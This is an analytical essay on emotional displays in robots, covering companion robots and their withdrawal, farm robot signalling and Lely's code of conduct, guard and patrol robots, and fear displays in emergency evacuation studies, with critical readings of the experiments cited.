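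These products have prompted calls in China for limits. In early July, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation issued a joint initiative on emotional companion robots. Industry experts and regulators stressed the need for clear ethical boundaries. The initiative also aims to promote the industry's growth. Its sponsors may agree more easily on a general principle such as "technology for good" than on rules for specific emotional displays, such as whether a robot should cry.

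Pre-orders show that people are interested in a robot, but not how much they will use it. Caixin's *Flashy Robot Demos at WAIC Mask Struggles With Real-World Deployment* (2026) reports that developers at a large AI conference in Shanghai that July said humanoids were still too immature for widespread commercial use. The U1's battery lasts two to four hours, so at first it may be available to console people for only part of the day.

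### Loneliness and dependence

Macdonald says that older people have reported feeling less lonely with social robots, and that people who can't keep a pet get some of the same companionship from animal-like ones. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) quotes a social media user who would gladly buy a U1 if it comforted her, reminded her to take medicine and called for help when she was ill, though only the comfort requires an emotional display.

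Critics fear that people will depend on such robots and spend less time with one another. Another user contrasted a companion that stays "endlessly gentle and compliant" with real relationships, which people often want to leave at the first sign of friction. That is conjecture, and the opposite is also possible. A robot might give a shy person some social practice, or give neighbours something to talk about. The residents in van Maris's study discussed the experiment with one another, which was a flaw in the research but slightly supports this second possibility.

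People depend on spectacles and guide dogs without harm, so dependence on a robot is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful if the robot replaces friends its owner would otherwise see, or if the company that makes it exploits the bond, for instance by making the owner feel guilty for saying goodbye. An hour with a robot displaces very little human contact for someone who has no visitors and no prospect of any, but it could displace a great deal for a teenager who has stopped answering friends' messages. The robot's emotional display can be identical in both homes, so we can't judge whether it does harm from its design alone.

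### When a company withdraws a robot

The user who wanted a U1 valued a companion that would never betray or abandon her. The robot's maker can't guarantee that. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, a talking robot with an animated face that cost about $800 and helped children practise social and emotional skills. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so even undamaged robots were about to stop talking.

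Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain to their children that Moxie would stop working. Some parents posted videos of children in tears, though the videos don't show how many children were distressed or for how long. Children also cry when a pet dies, and few people conclude that families should not keep pets. But Embodied had chosen to make Moxie depend on its servers, and it could have prepared a replacement for them before it ran out of money. It later released software that let technically confident owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

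Families reconsidered what they had just done when Cozmo looked sad, so a child might wonder what they did wrong if their robot's final display, as it loses its connection, is a sad one. No experiment has established this, but a company can easily avoid the risk by having the robot explain why it is losing its connection and then appear to fall asleep, like Oberlender and Erel's folding robot arm.

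van Maris's team planned for the end of its study from the start. Each participant received a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the experimenter's contact details in case they wanted to see the robot again. The researchers thought it would have been unethical to study attachment without offering this. They did so after about an hour of contact, so a company that sells years of companionship should do more. It could give several months' notice, let the robot work without its servers, and allow owners to keep whatever the robot has stored about their conversations.

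A company might also withdraw parts of a companion in less obvious ways, such as by changing its voice in an update or moving its affectionate phrases into a more expensive subscription. Macdonald suggests that augmented reality could extend the life of old robots by giving them new faces and voices. This would help owners who miss having a companion, but would do less for a child who misses Moxie in particular.

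### Telling comfort from harm

A trial could separate the benefits of a companion robot from those of its emotional displays. For a year, researchers would give lonely volunteers either an expressive robot, the same robot with its emotional displays switched off, or regular visits from a person. Comparing the two robots would show what the displays add. Comparing the expressive robot with the visits would show whether a care service that chose the robot for convenience was giving up a more effective remedy for loneliness.

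A trial of a home robot that displays emotions would need to measure more than whether people liked it. Researchers could ask participants about loneliness and sleep, record the time they spent with others and the money they spent on the robot, and interview the rest of the household. If loneliness fell and participants saw their friends as often as before, the robot would be a comfort. If they used it more and more but stayed just as lonely and saw their friends less, it would probably be doing harm. The trial would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation, and more to study the few who become strongly attached.

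At the end of the study, the researchers could take the robots away for a month, with the volunteers' agreement and a promise to return them. Some sadness would be normal. Distress that did not fade, or that stopped people eating or going out, would be evidence of harmful dependence.

A simpler test would be enough for emotional displays on chore robots. Researchers could jam the brushes of robot vacuum cleaners in a hundred homes, have each robot show a sad face, an icon of the brush or both, and count how many people in each group cleaned the brush.

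## Emotional displays on farms and other worksites

Misreading a robot's display is more dangerous on a farm than at home. A farmworker who misreads a jammed machine may have a hand inside it when it starts again, whereas misreading the sad face of a jammed vacuum cleaner wastes only a few minutes.

Research offers little guidance on what emotions a farm machine should display. Even on the broader question of how farmworkers interact with new automated systems, *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021) reports "surprisingly little research". In *Bridging HRI Theory and Practice* (2024), Cila, González and colleagues still described research on human-robot interaction in farming as scarce. The most direct evidence comes from one manufacturer's rules for its robots' signals, measurements of cows living with a faceless cleaning robot, and interviews with fruit pickers. None of these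 tested a farm machine that looked happy or sad. The closest experiment put an emotional face beside a robot arm in a laboratory, so any advice about emotional displays on farm machines is an inference.

### What workers need to know

People near a farm robot need to know whether it is about to move, which way it will go, whether it has broken down and whether they can safely approach it. They may need to find this out from across a barn, while an engine is running and their hands are full.

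The Dutch company Lely makes robots that milk cows, deliver feed and clear manure. Its feed pusher used an orange light to show that it was moving, its feed distributor used white and red lights, and its manure cleaner had no lights. Farmers often bought several of these robots and had to learn each one's signals separately. *Robot Code of Conduct for Automated Dairy Farming* (Gonzalez Gonzalez, 2022) quotes a farmer who often could not tell where a robot would go, which was a particular problem when driving past it in a tractor. The moving robots also all made the same beep, which faded into the background noise, and many people disconnected it.

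Familiarity can also lead people to trust a machine too much. Cila's team learned that farmers had switched off the safety sensor on a robotic feed kitchen because they thought they could predict its movements. A friendly manner might make such overtrust more likely by making the machine seem safer without changing how it moved.

In *Robot-assisted fruit harvesting*, Guevara, Wariyapperuma and colleagues (2024) studied robots that carry crops for pickers. They expect clear communication to affect both safety and the stress of pickers who have never worked with a robot. A good signal should let people stop watching the machine and get on with their work. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a survey of meat-industry experts that measured whether they felt they had to monitor a robot, as well as whether they felt safe. Researchers who test emotional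 displays at work should also ask about monitoring, because a worker can like a robot's face and still have to watch its blade.

### Lely's code of conduct

Between September 2021 and February 2022, Cila's team worked with Lely on a code of conduct for how its robots communicate. The researchers interviewed 55 employees, six outside roboticists and four farmers, and visited a robotised dairy farm six times. In one workshop, nine employees chose five values for the robots from a list of 20 that the team had drawn from company documents. The five were accuracy, reliability, efficiency, clarity and friendliness. In a second workshop, nine engineers discussed how to put these values into practice.

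The result, Lely's *Robot Code of Conduct*, explains the values through 13 short stories, most of them told by an imaginary robot. It also includes worksheets for designers and a proposed set of lights, sounds and buttons. The table lists some of the proposed signals.

| Situation | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is on | Green, pulsing slowly | None specified |
| It needs attention, but not urgently | Orange, pulsing | Two-second tone, then four seconds of silence |
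| It has stopped and needs help urgently | Red, flashing | The same tone, louder, with one second of silence |
| Someone has solved the problem | One green pulse | One short, high beep |
| It is about to change direction | Lamp on that side, two seconds beforehand | None specified |

The urgent alarm has the same pitch as the milder one but is louder and has shorter gaps. People also speak faster and louder when they are agitated, so the alarm uses some of the same cues as an emotional display. But a farmer can respond to it correctly without thinking the robot is frightened.

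Lely wants its robots to adapt their tone to the listener and the occasion. Status reports should be neutral and "leave no room for interpretation". Robots should give farmers solutions and technicians explanations. A robot that malfunctions should acknowledge the error and show an interest in improving. If something else caused the problem, it should suggest what the farmer could do. Robots can say "please", "thank you" and "sorry", but urgency takes priority over manners. A cartoon warns against misplaced politeness by showing a robot that tells Mr Becker the barn is on fire only after wishing him good morning, hoping he is well and regretting the interruption to his coffee break.

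The code thus allows emotional wording but does not give the robots emotional faces. Its clarity requirement would count against most such faces, because people make up their own explanations for them, as Herdel's participants did for her drone. The code also handles low batteries differently from the Stanford team, whose drone acted tired. Lely's mobile robots charge themselves, so most people in the barn don't need to know the battery level, and the code puts it in an app for those who do. A drooping robot would needlessly distract everyone else, since it would already be on its way to charge.

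Gonzalez Gonzalez found that employees in the first workshop considered ideas that imply emotion, such as care, relevant only to humans. Yet the final code calls for robots that are "helpful and caring". Its examples mostly concern conduct, such as keeping out of people's way and checking whether a cow is strong enough for a gentle push. A robot can do these things without appearing to feel anything. One farmer who helped assess the code agreed that a robot could be more considerate, and said this would mean letting the farmer know beforehand.

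Lely's advice that robots should look "confident, accurate and sturdy" is risky when a robot has lost its bearings. The robot should not look confident then, because a farmer who trusted its appearance might leave it blocking a feeding alley. The advice makes more sense when a robot's wandering movements alarm people for no reason. The code elsewhere recommends showing a robot's limitations and warns against making users overconfident. Lely's designers would have to put those recommendations ahead of looking confident whenever they conflict.

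Twenty-seven employees evaluated the code, and Lely was using it in new projects when Cila and colleagues published their paper. The company also created the job of robot interaction designer. This shows the code was useful to Lely's staff, but the researchers acknowledge that the company may still need to test its effects. Only four of the 65 people interviewed were farmers, so the code is better evidence of what a manufacturer considers good communication than of what helps on a farm. Two farmers who lived ten minutes apart wanted different things from their robots.

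### Cows as an audience

Lely counts cows among its robots' users, and the code includes signals for them. A robot should always use the same beep to announce food or cleaning. The milking robot should attract a cow by offering her something she wants. When a cow blocks a robot's path, the robot should push her gently and persistently so that she learns to move.

Signals to cows rely on the cows learning what follows them. People take a smile as a sign of pleasure because they have grown up among people who smile. A cow has no comparable experience of human faces on machines, so a smiling screen may be just a bright shape on a moving box to her. She could perhaps learn that the shape comes before food, but a frown would work just as well, and a beep would also reach her when she was facing away.

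Doerfler, Lehermeier and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological and Behavioral Responses of Dairy Cattle*, measured how 36 cows on three Bavarian farms reacted to a new manure robot. The robot was about 1.5 metres long, had quiet motors and cleaned the walkways at 4 to 5.5 metres a minute. For a week before it started work and for three separate weeks afterwards, the researchers recorded the cows' heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress.

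In the robot's first week, heart rate variability in resting cows fell from 9.0 to 8.2 milliseconds, but it had risen to 9.3 by the next round of measurements. The cows' behaviour changed later and for longer. During 14 hours of observation a day, their time lying down rose from 321 minutes to 366 by the last week, while their time standing in the walkways fell from 71 minutes to 55. Levels of a stress hormone's breakdown products in their dung did not change significantly.

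Doerfler and colleagues conclude that the cows were mildly stressed at first and then coped by avoiding the robot. They suggest that the robot's novelty and changing routes caused the stress, and that its low speed helped the cows adjust. These explanations are plausible, but they did not compare fixed routes with changing ones, or slow robots with fast ones. They also had no comparison herd without a robot over the same months. Cows lie down when they are comfortable as well as when they are avoiding something, so the extra rest could even have been an improvement. Cila's team therefore slightly overstates the finding by citing the study as evidence that unpredictable movements caused the stress.

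Research on milking robots fits the idea that predictability matters. *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* summarises studies that found no significant differences between robotic and conventional milking in cows' heart rates, stress hormones or kicking. Cows walk to a milking robot, which stays in one place, whereas a manure robot comes to them. But the two machines differ in many other ways, including that cows get food while being milked by a robot.

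Movements that express emotion could make a robot less predictable to animals. Suppose a manure robot wiggled after finishing a round and crept along when its tank was full. The farmer might enjoy the wiggle and understand the creeping, but the cows would have to adjust to a machine whose movements changed from hour to hour. Where people and livestock share a space, it would be safer to show the robot's status on the farmer's phone and keep its movements the same.

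We can infer little about drones from the results on manure robots, because drones are louder, approach from above and can follow an animal that walks away. Even the tired drone flew at least five times as fast as these robots, so a speed that looks tired to a person might still startle a cow. Before using an expressive drone over livestock, a farmer would need to know how the animals reacted to ordinary drone flights at various heights and speeds, and whether those reactions faded.

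### What fruit pickers want

Malik, Brandão and Coopamootoo (2025) interviewed UK farmworkers about privacy, safety and inclusivity for *Harvesting Perspectives*, a King's College London study. According to *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (STAI CDT, 2025), an article from Malik's doctoral training centre, workers described difficult and sometimes unsafe conditions, discrimination and harassment. They feared that robots would bring more surveillance and weaken the camaraderie that helped them through the work.

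They also said they would welcome robots that could reduce heavy lifting, spot hazards, help in an emergency or train new workers. Some hoped robots could make managers treat them more fairly.

Malik does not mention anyone asking for a robot with a friendly face. This is only weak evidence that workers don't want one, because the interviews were about other subjects. But the wishes workers did express help a designer set priorities. A robot that carries crates does more for a picker with a sore back than a robot that displays sympathy. A cheerful robot also would not restore the camaraderie if it replaced the person who used to work in the next row.

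Malik argues that farm robots should protect workers' dignity as well as their safety. An emotional display could undermine that dignity even if it deceived nobody. If a robot looked disappointed whenever a picker slowed down, it would criticize her in front of her colleagues for missing a target that her employer had set. She could not argue with the robot about the heat or the state of the crop, as she could with a supervisor.

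### Friendly faces and surveillance

A fruit-carrying robot needs sensors to avoid people, and an employer might use the same sensors to count how often each picker rests. A smile could make pickers less wary of the robot, even though it gives them no reason to accept the counting. This is plausible because, in experiments elsewhere, people confided in MIT's Boxie and overtrusted the attentive robot dog. Neither experiment involved an employer, though, and pickers who already distrust management might see the smile as an insult.

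People who feel watched want specific information. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, one participant described his questions about a drone: "Why is this thing here? What's it looking at?" He also wanted to know whether it was observing him. A farmworker's situation is different, but a picker could reasonably ask the same questions, and a friendly face on the drone wouldn't help her answer them. A light that comes on whenever the camera records would help in part, but she would still need to know who sees the recordings and whether they affect her pay.

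Surveillance can also serve workers' interests. The same recording could expose a manager who harasses pickers, and some of Malik's interviewees wanted that kind of accountability. Whether recordings protect or threaten pickers depends largely on who controls them. An employer who wanted pickers to accept cameras could give their representatives access to the recordings and ban using them to set targets. Those terms would give pickers a reason to agree, while a robot's smile would only make it easier for them to forget the camera.

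An experiment could test whether a robot's friendly appearance makes pickers less likely to object to its recording. Researchers could give some pickers a smiling robot and others the same robot without a face, and explain to both groups what it records. After a week, they could ask the pickers what the robot had recorded and whether they wanted it to keep recording. If those with the smiling robot were more willing but remembered less about the recording, the smile would have reduced their objections without addressing the reasons for them.

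### Lights and faces beside a robot arm

In *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays*, Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether an emotional face adds anything to a light when a person and a robot share a workspace. Participants put together ten pairs of toy blocks as quickly as they could while a robot arm delivered some of the parts. The researchers told them beforehand that a green light on the arm meant it would stop if a hand got in its way, and a red light meant it would not.

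Each person did the task in three rounds. One round had only the lights. In another, a tablet also showed a neutral face that reacted when a hand got in the way, looking watchful if the arm would stop and angry if it would not. In the remaining round, the face gave its warning before the arm moved. The first three rows of the table are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Lights only | Face reacts | Face warns in advance |
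|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate collisions | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Robot communicated its intent clearly | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Robot seemed interactive | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Time to finish the task | 110.8 s | 114.7 s | 113.1 s |
| Time with a hand in the arm's path under the red light | 0.51 s | 0.68 s | 0.58 s |

Participants rated six qualities, and only the ratings for interactivity differed significantly, with the reacting face scoring higher than the lights alone. That difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. The angry face was supposed to keep hands out of the arm's path, but hands spent slightly longer there when it appeared, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

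The experiment leaves open whether faces are useful. Technical faults left only 18 usable participants, 16 of them men and most already familiar with the robot, so the 1.4-point rise in clarity might prove real in a larger group. One participant said the face made them more cautious, while another barely looked at the robot. The lights already gave people the information they needed, and no round had a face without lights, so the study can't show how well a face would work alone. Nobody collided with the arm in any round, so it also can't show whether a face prevents accidents.

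Before the main experiment, the team mounted the tablet at the height of a human head. People looking down at their blocks couldn't see it properly, so the researchers moved it to the table. The natural height for a face may be wrong for someone at work. A strawberry picker bent over a row would have the same trouble seeing a robot that smiled at head height.

### Whether plain signals are enough

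The best argument for emotional displays at work is that people can understand them without training. A new seasonal picker may speak a different language from the supervisor and never have seen a robot. Even plain signals can confuse such a person. In Lely's code, a green light can mean that a robot is on, that it is moving outside the barn, that someone has solved a problem or that a tank is full, depending on which light it is and how it flashes. A newcomer might understand a robot shrinking back from an obstacle more quickly than these lights.

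Some evidence suggests that emotional displays can speed up work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which happy and angry faces made people 20% more efficient at playing noughts and crosses with a robot and reduced errors by 30%. But players have to attend to their opponent, whereas a worker in a shared space is usually attending to something else. In Ibrahim's own experiment, rounds with faces took slightly longer, though the difference was not significant.

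Even a display that people understand at once may give them too little information. Lely's worksheet for a milking robot that is running out of a cleaning chemical divides the message into three stages. The robot has to get the farmer's attention, explain that it needs a refill and show which chemical to add. A worried face could get the farmer's attention, but so could an orange light, and the other two stages would need words or a symbol.

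Misreading an emotion could also be dangerous. Some people mistook the frightened expression of Herdel's drone for a sad one. A worker who made the same mistake with a harvester might walk towards its blades to help. A red light and a loud alarm are less likely to attract sympathy, so machines that can injure people should use those for warnings, even if a face is quicker to read.

For less urgent messages, designers can choose movements that are useful even if nobody reads an emotion into them. For example, a fruit-carrying robot could slow down and pause for two seconds before every turn. A new picker might think it looked hesitant and an experienced one might not, but both would have more time to step out of the way.

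## Emotional displays in security work and emergencies

A visitor whom a robot stops at a gate has a few seconds to learn what its lights mean, while a farmworker has a season. The visitor never agreed to meet the robot and may have nobody else to ask. The robot may also give orders, and a display that makes people obey more readily helps them only when the order is right. Hotel guests who ignore a robot that has detected smoke may die in their rooms, but if it has mistaken steam for smoke, guests who obey may get hurt on the stairs.

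Studies of guard robots often mix authority, friendliness and emotion. A robot has authority when people accept that it may tell them what to do. A uniform can help it gain authority even if it shows no emotion, and a robot can look furious without having any authority. A polite request is friendly but need not be emotional. Most experiments varied authority or politeness, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a guard robot should look angry or pleased.

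### A guard robot that spread its arms

*Robot authority and human obedience* (Agrawal and Williams, 2017) describes a robot that acted as a security guard in a public building. It stood in front of an exit on Sunday afternoons and told people to use another one 30 metres away. In the first version, it spoke in a low voice and held a sign saying the exit was closed. In the main version, it had no sign, but if people kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms to convey displeasure. When they stepped back, it closed its arms to show approval.

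People rated the arm-spreading robot more aggressive (2.35 versus 1.73 on a five-point scale), but they were no more obedient. In the first version, 29 of 37 people (78%) chose the other exit, as did 29 of 48 (60%) in the main one. Among those who met the arm-spreading robot, the people who disobeyed rated it about as aggressive as those who obeyed.

This is a poor test of anger. The sign may have persuaded people in the first version, and with groups this small, the 18-point gap could be due to chance. Even the arm-spreading robot scored low for aggression, and some people thought it looked cute. Obeying it also required only a short walk.

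Agrawal and Williams also found that people who disobeyed the robot considered its behaviour less safe, which suggests that a guard robot should try to make people feel safe. But the questionnaire asked how safe people felt on a scale where 5 meant "extremely unsafe", so some may have reversed their answers. People also gave these ratings after deciding whether to obey, so those who had ignored the robot may have rated it less safe to justify their decision.

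*Security and guidance* describes a humanoid built with a security company to patrol large indoor areas. In an experiment with 55 people, it served as both a guard, a role needed mostly at night, and a guide, needed mostly by day. Its behaviour, and whether it seemed authoritative or kind, influenced what people thought of its appearance and effectiveness. A designer could therefore give one robot a different manner for each role. But the results concern people's impressions, and people may still ignore a robot they consider effective.

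### Polite robots that correct people

*Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) reports tests of robots that corrected members of the public in Japan. The first robot worked for 13 days in a football goods shop. It had a child's voice, guided customers to products and asked people without face masks to put one on. It made this request only four times, and three people complied. Of 30 customers interviewed, 27 accepted the idea of such a robot, but the robot had not corrected any of them.

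The second robot wore a guard's uniform and managed the queue for a train ride at a children's event. Over ten days it served 2,486 visitors and spent only 2% of its time correcting them. People standing in the wrong place moved in 52 of the 54 incidents Edirisinghe counted. Some parents said they would obey such a robot to set their children an example. The trial did not compare the robot with a human guard or a painted line, and its effect on families in a queue may not extend to thieves.

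The interviews give a reason to keep emotion out of such corrections. Of 73 visitors the robot had not corrected, 43 expected to accept a correction more easily from a robot than from a person, and 15 of those said this was because a robot's words carry no emotion. One visitor it did correct found it less annoying than a human because it was "just explaining facts without emotion". An angry face would remove this advantage. However, most of these visitors were only imagining being corrected, and Edirisinghe didn't test a robot that showed emotion. Another corrected visitor was scared because he couldn't anticipate what the robot would say next, and a readable expression might have helped him.

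Politeness seems to help too. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) summarises research by Inbar in which people found polite guard robots friendlier, fairer and less intimidating.

### Compliance without authority

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to give robots authority without making them harsh. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of the humanoid robot Pepper guiding a museum visitor. In one version, Pepper gave short answers and moved steadily. In the second, it chatted freely, paused for between half a second and five seconds before replying, moved unevenly and commented on things behind it. The team expected the second version to seem more authoritative, because people might credit it with advanced intelligence or suspect that a human was controlling it.

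People rated its authority slightly lower (3.87 compared with 4.09) but agreed to slightly more of its four requests (3.53 on average compared with 3.42). The requests included walking with the robot to its charger and donating 1,000 yen, although nobody had to pay. One explanation Chang and colleagues offer is that the better conversation made people more comfortable with the robot. That seems more likely than the robot having authority that the ratings missed, since people readily do small favours for someone they have enjoyed talking to.

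Neither version was meant to display an emotion, and a difference of a tenth of a request is tiny. Still, the result suggests that researchers should be careful about how they measure authority, because people may do what a pleasant robot asks without accepting its right to give orders, and that right matters most when the order is unwelcome.

### Threatening drones

A drone that looks angry might scare off an intruder before anyone has to use force, whereas a silent camera might only record the break-in. But an intruder has a reason to leave only if staying has consequences. If no guard ever comes, regular trespassers will learn to ignore the angry display.

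McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, had men play a school shooter for five minutes, with or without robots interfering. When the robots raced into their path with a siren, flashing lights and smoke, the men shot 46.6% fewer victims than men who faced no robot. Adding the siren and lights to a robot that got in the way made no significant difference, but adding smoke did. The siren and lights were the closest the experiment came to a threatening display, so the results support blocking an attacker's view more than alarming him. However, the players knew that nothing could hurt them, and a real attacker might react differently to a siren.

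A threatening drone can also intimidate people who have done nothing wrong. In *Drones for Intimidation*, Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union collects reports from Minneapolis during a surge of federal immigration agents. One activist woke to find a drone hovering outside her second-storey bedroom window. In another city, observers reported a drone flying low in front of people's faces after a protest. Stanley suspects federal agencies, but nobody has confirmed who flew the drones.

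A drone can threaten someone just by flying close to them, and none of the reports mentions a drone with an angry face. To stop this kind of intimidation, a rule would have to limit how close drones may come to people and for how long, since a ban on angry expressions would not prevent it.

A robot may also display anger at someone who has done nothing wrong. In the queue trial, the system referred 101 cases of apparent misbehaviour to a human operator, who rejected 39 as false. Without that check, the robot would have corrected 39 innocent individuals or groups. Being wrongly corrected by a polite robot in a queue is embarrassing, but an angry robot at night could make an innocent person run or lash out, and a guard watching on a screen might take running as a sign of guilt.

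A guard robot can be firm without displaying anger. McClurg and Wagner cite research by Goetz in which people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. A drone over a railway yard could say in a serious voice that the yard is closed and a train is due, then give directions to the gate. A lost walker could use the directions to leave, and a thief would know that the drone had seen him.

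### Friendly patrol robots

The American company Knightscope makes wheeled security robots that patrol car parks, shopping centres and other sites. According to sponsored content in National Geographic (2021), the company hopes people will see the robots as friendly, but also expects their presence to deter criminals. The same piece cites a 46% fall in crime reports and a 27% rise in arrests after police deployed one in Huntington Park, California. Without figures from similar places that had no robot, we can't tell how much the robot contributed to these changes or whether its friendliness helped.

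The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that police and manufacturers use the robots' playfulness to win goodwill for surveillance. A Los Angeles shopping district held a contest to name its robot, and Knightscope valued the robot's publicity at more than $5.8 million. The robots proposed for Huntington Park had cameras that could read number plates and equipment that could identify nearby smartphones, which someone taking a selfie with a robot might not suspect.

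Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this worry more plausible. A humanoid robot collected more data from people than a kiosk that gathered the same kind of information, and raised little or no concern. The experiment did not compare facial expressions, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional displays.

Edirisinghe designed a third robot both to encourage customers and to discourage bad behaviour. It worked in a hat shop for 11 days, recognising what customers were doing and making friendly remarks about it. The remarks were also meant to deter misconduct by showing customers that the robot had noticed them. Many customers liked it, but some felt watched, and it remained unclear whether it prevented any misconduct. Its remarks at least made the monitoring obvious, which a fixed smile would not do.

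People can also find a patrol robot reassuring. In *Robots in the City* (2026), people compared photographs of streets with and without robots, and some felt safer with a robot at night but not by day. One man said that on a street that already felt safe, "the robot felt like a threat instead". A woman found a delivery robot reassuring in the dark because it gave off light, but she did not feel safer with a humanoid robot, which was unfamiliar to her. A lamp on a patrol robot could reassure her without any display of emotion.

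Whether a security robot reassures people depends partly on how closely the police usually watch them. The 17 people Marcu's team interviewed would accept some surveillance in riskier places to prevent crime, but objected to face recognition. The interviews also raised concerns about marginalised communities, though none of the participants was Black. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) reports that police have often sent robots to patrol low-income Black neighbourhoods, and that the affected communities had no part in developing the robots. A cheerful robot that pleases shoppers may seem to mock residents who never agreed to the patrols.

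A robot's reputation may also affect people more than its emotional displays do. According to *Safe Spot* (2024), news coverage of police and military tests strongly influences how the public sees robot dogs. A wagging tail may not reassure someone who has seen a robot dog in a report about weapons. A phone number for the person in charge and a sign saying what the robot records would give people information they could check.

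### A frightened robot at a mock disaster site

*Improving Request Compliance through Robot Affect* (Moshkina, 2012) reports the most direct test of an emotional display in an emergency. Each participant played an inspector at the mock site of a recent explosion, set up in part of a university laboratory with debris and warning tape. The guide was a humanoid NAO robot, which stood on a platform and could not change its facial expression. The experimenter told participants that the robot's sensors could detect things humans could not.

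Partway through the tour, the overhead lights went out. NAO pointed at the accident site and said something was wrong. It then told the inspector the structure was no longer sound and "we need to evacuate immediately". It turned towards the door and said, "Please proceed to the exit."

The robot said the same words to everyone, but its manner varied by group. With one group it showed no emotion. With another it seemed nervous, lowering its head, glancing from side to side, clenching its hands and speaking faster and at a higher pitch. With a third it did all this and also crouched with a hand in front of its face, as if terrified. Moshkina had valid questionnaires from 43 people and video of 41.

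| Measure | No emotion | Nervous | Nervous and frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with valid questionnaires | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Moved at the first, indirect request | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 13 |
| Average time to reach a floor marker after the direct request | 6.7 s | 5.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Walked beyond the marker | 50% | Over 70% | Over 75% |
| Nervousness afterwards (1 = not at all, 3 = moderately) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

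The emotional displays seem to have made people respond sooner, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall difference in response times was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.09). The difference was significant when Moshkina compared the unemotional robot with the two emotional ones together (*p* < 0.044). She had planned this comparison because she expected both emotional robots to speed people up. The groups were too small for a meaningful test of how far people walked.

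The clearest result is that eight of the 27 people with an emotional robot moved at the indirect request, while none of those with an unemotional robot did. If the displays had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time. The times in the table are harder to interpret because people who had already taken a few steps towards the exit had less far to walk when the timing began. The two results therefore partly measure the same thing.

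The full display of fear made people significantly more nervous than the unemotional robot did. A display of nervousness alone did not, and the effect on people's overall negative mood was again marginal. Moshkina suggests that nervous people may be more alert to danger. That may be true of one person a few steps from a clearly marked door, but in a crowded stairwell the same nervousness might make people push.

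The experiment can't separate fear from urgency, because the emotional robots also spoke faster and at a higher pitch. A calm but urgent voice might have worked as well. Moshkina cites earlier research in which a robot's anxious voice slightly improved people's work as a deadline approached, but that result is ambiguous in the same way. An experiment could compare a frightened voice with an urgent one at the same speed and volume.

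### When the alarm is false

In Moshkina's experiment, people moved faster in response to a false alarm that the laboratory was about to collapse, which they had no way to check. A robot that displayed fear because of a faulty sensor would presumably have the same effect, so its display could lead people to overtrust it.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the alarm is right and on what a mistake costs. Adding a display of fear does more good than harm if:

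*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the share of alarms that are real. *B* is the average harm the display prevents in a real emergency by getting people out sooner, and *C* is the average harm it causes in a false alarm.

Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real, and that the display prevents 50 units of harm when it is. In an office, a false alarm might do one unit of harm, mostly lost time. The display prevents 2.5 units per alarm on average and causes 0.95, so it is worth using. In an intensive care ward, where moving patients is dangerous, a false alarm might do ten units of harm. The display would still prevent 2.5 units per alarm but would cause 9.5. These numbers are invented, but they show why a robot that displays fear could be right for one building and wrong for another, even if both had the same sensor.

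The calculation treats each alarm separately, but *B* would shrink with every false alarm. Office staff who have hurried outside five times because a robot displayed fear may stay at their desks the sixth time. A designer could reserve the fear display for readings that two separate sensors confirm, and use a calm request to investigate for the rest.

The robot should also say what it has detected. If it reports a high gas reading, a rescuer can check that against her own meter, which she can't do with a display of fear. Reporting evidence takes longer than crouching to show fear, so in a fast-moving emergency the robot might have to order people out first and give the reason as they leave.

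### Survivors and rescue teams

A person trapped under rubble can't run, and a robot that displayed terror would add to their distress. Bethel and Murphy tested a calmer approach in a simulated disaster. According to Moshkina's summary, people who met expressive robots were calmer, found the robots friendlier and spent more time facing them. These robots, which did not look human, expressed themselves through movement, posture, colour and sound.

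A rescue robot needs to keep survivors calm even as it approaches. *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots* (2023) reports that people were more likely to run away from a rescue drone the faster it approached, and that a dog-shaped drone reduced this reaction. Slowing down for the last few metres could reassure a survivor whatever the drone looks like, though even a short delay matters if it is carrying medicine.

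Rescue workers need information more than comfort. *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* (Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a robot could use displays of emotion to tell a rescue team what was happening. Voices are hard to hear at noisy rescue sites, and text messages can arrive late or not at all, so a visible display might get through when they don't.

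The team ran three online studies. In the first, 112 people chose which of 11 emotions and moods a robot should show in ten common rescue situations. The second, with 223 people, used a theory that rates the emotional meaning of words by how good, powerful and active they seem. Designers can use such ratings to choose an emotion for a new situation or a different robot without asking people to match every situation with an emotion. The third measured how well 151 people playing rescue workers understood the situation while a robot showed emotions with coloured lights.

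Akgun and colleagues conclude that emotions can usefully supplement other messages. But almost any second signal should help when a text message fails. A trained team might do as well with a plain code, such as two blue flashes for a survivor. The case for emotional lights is therefore stronger with untrained people, as it is on farms. The participants also all watched from home, without smoke, exhaustion or a colleague shouting.

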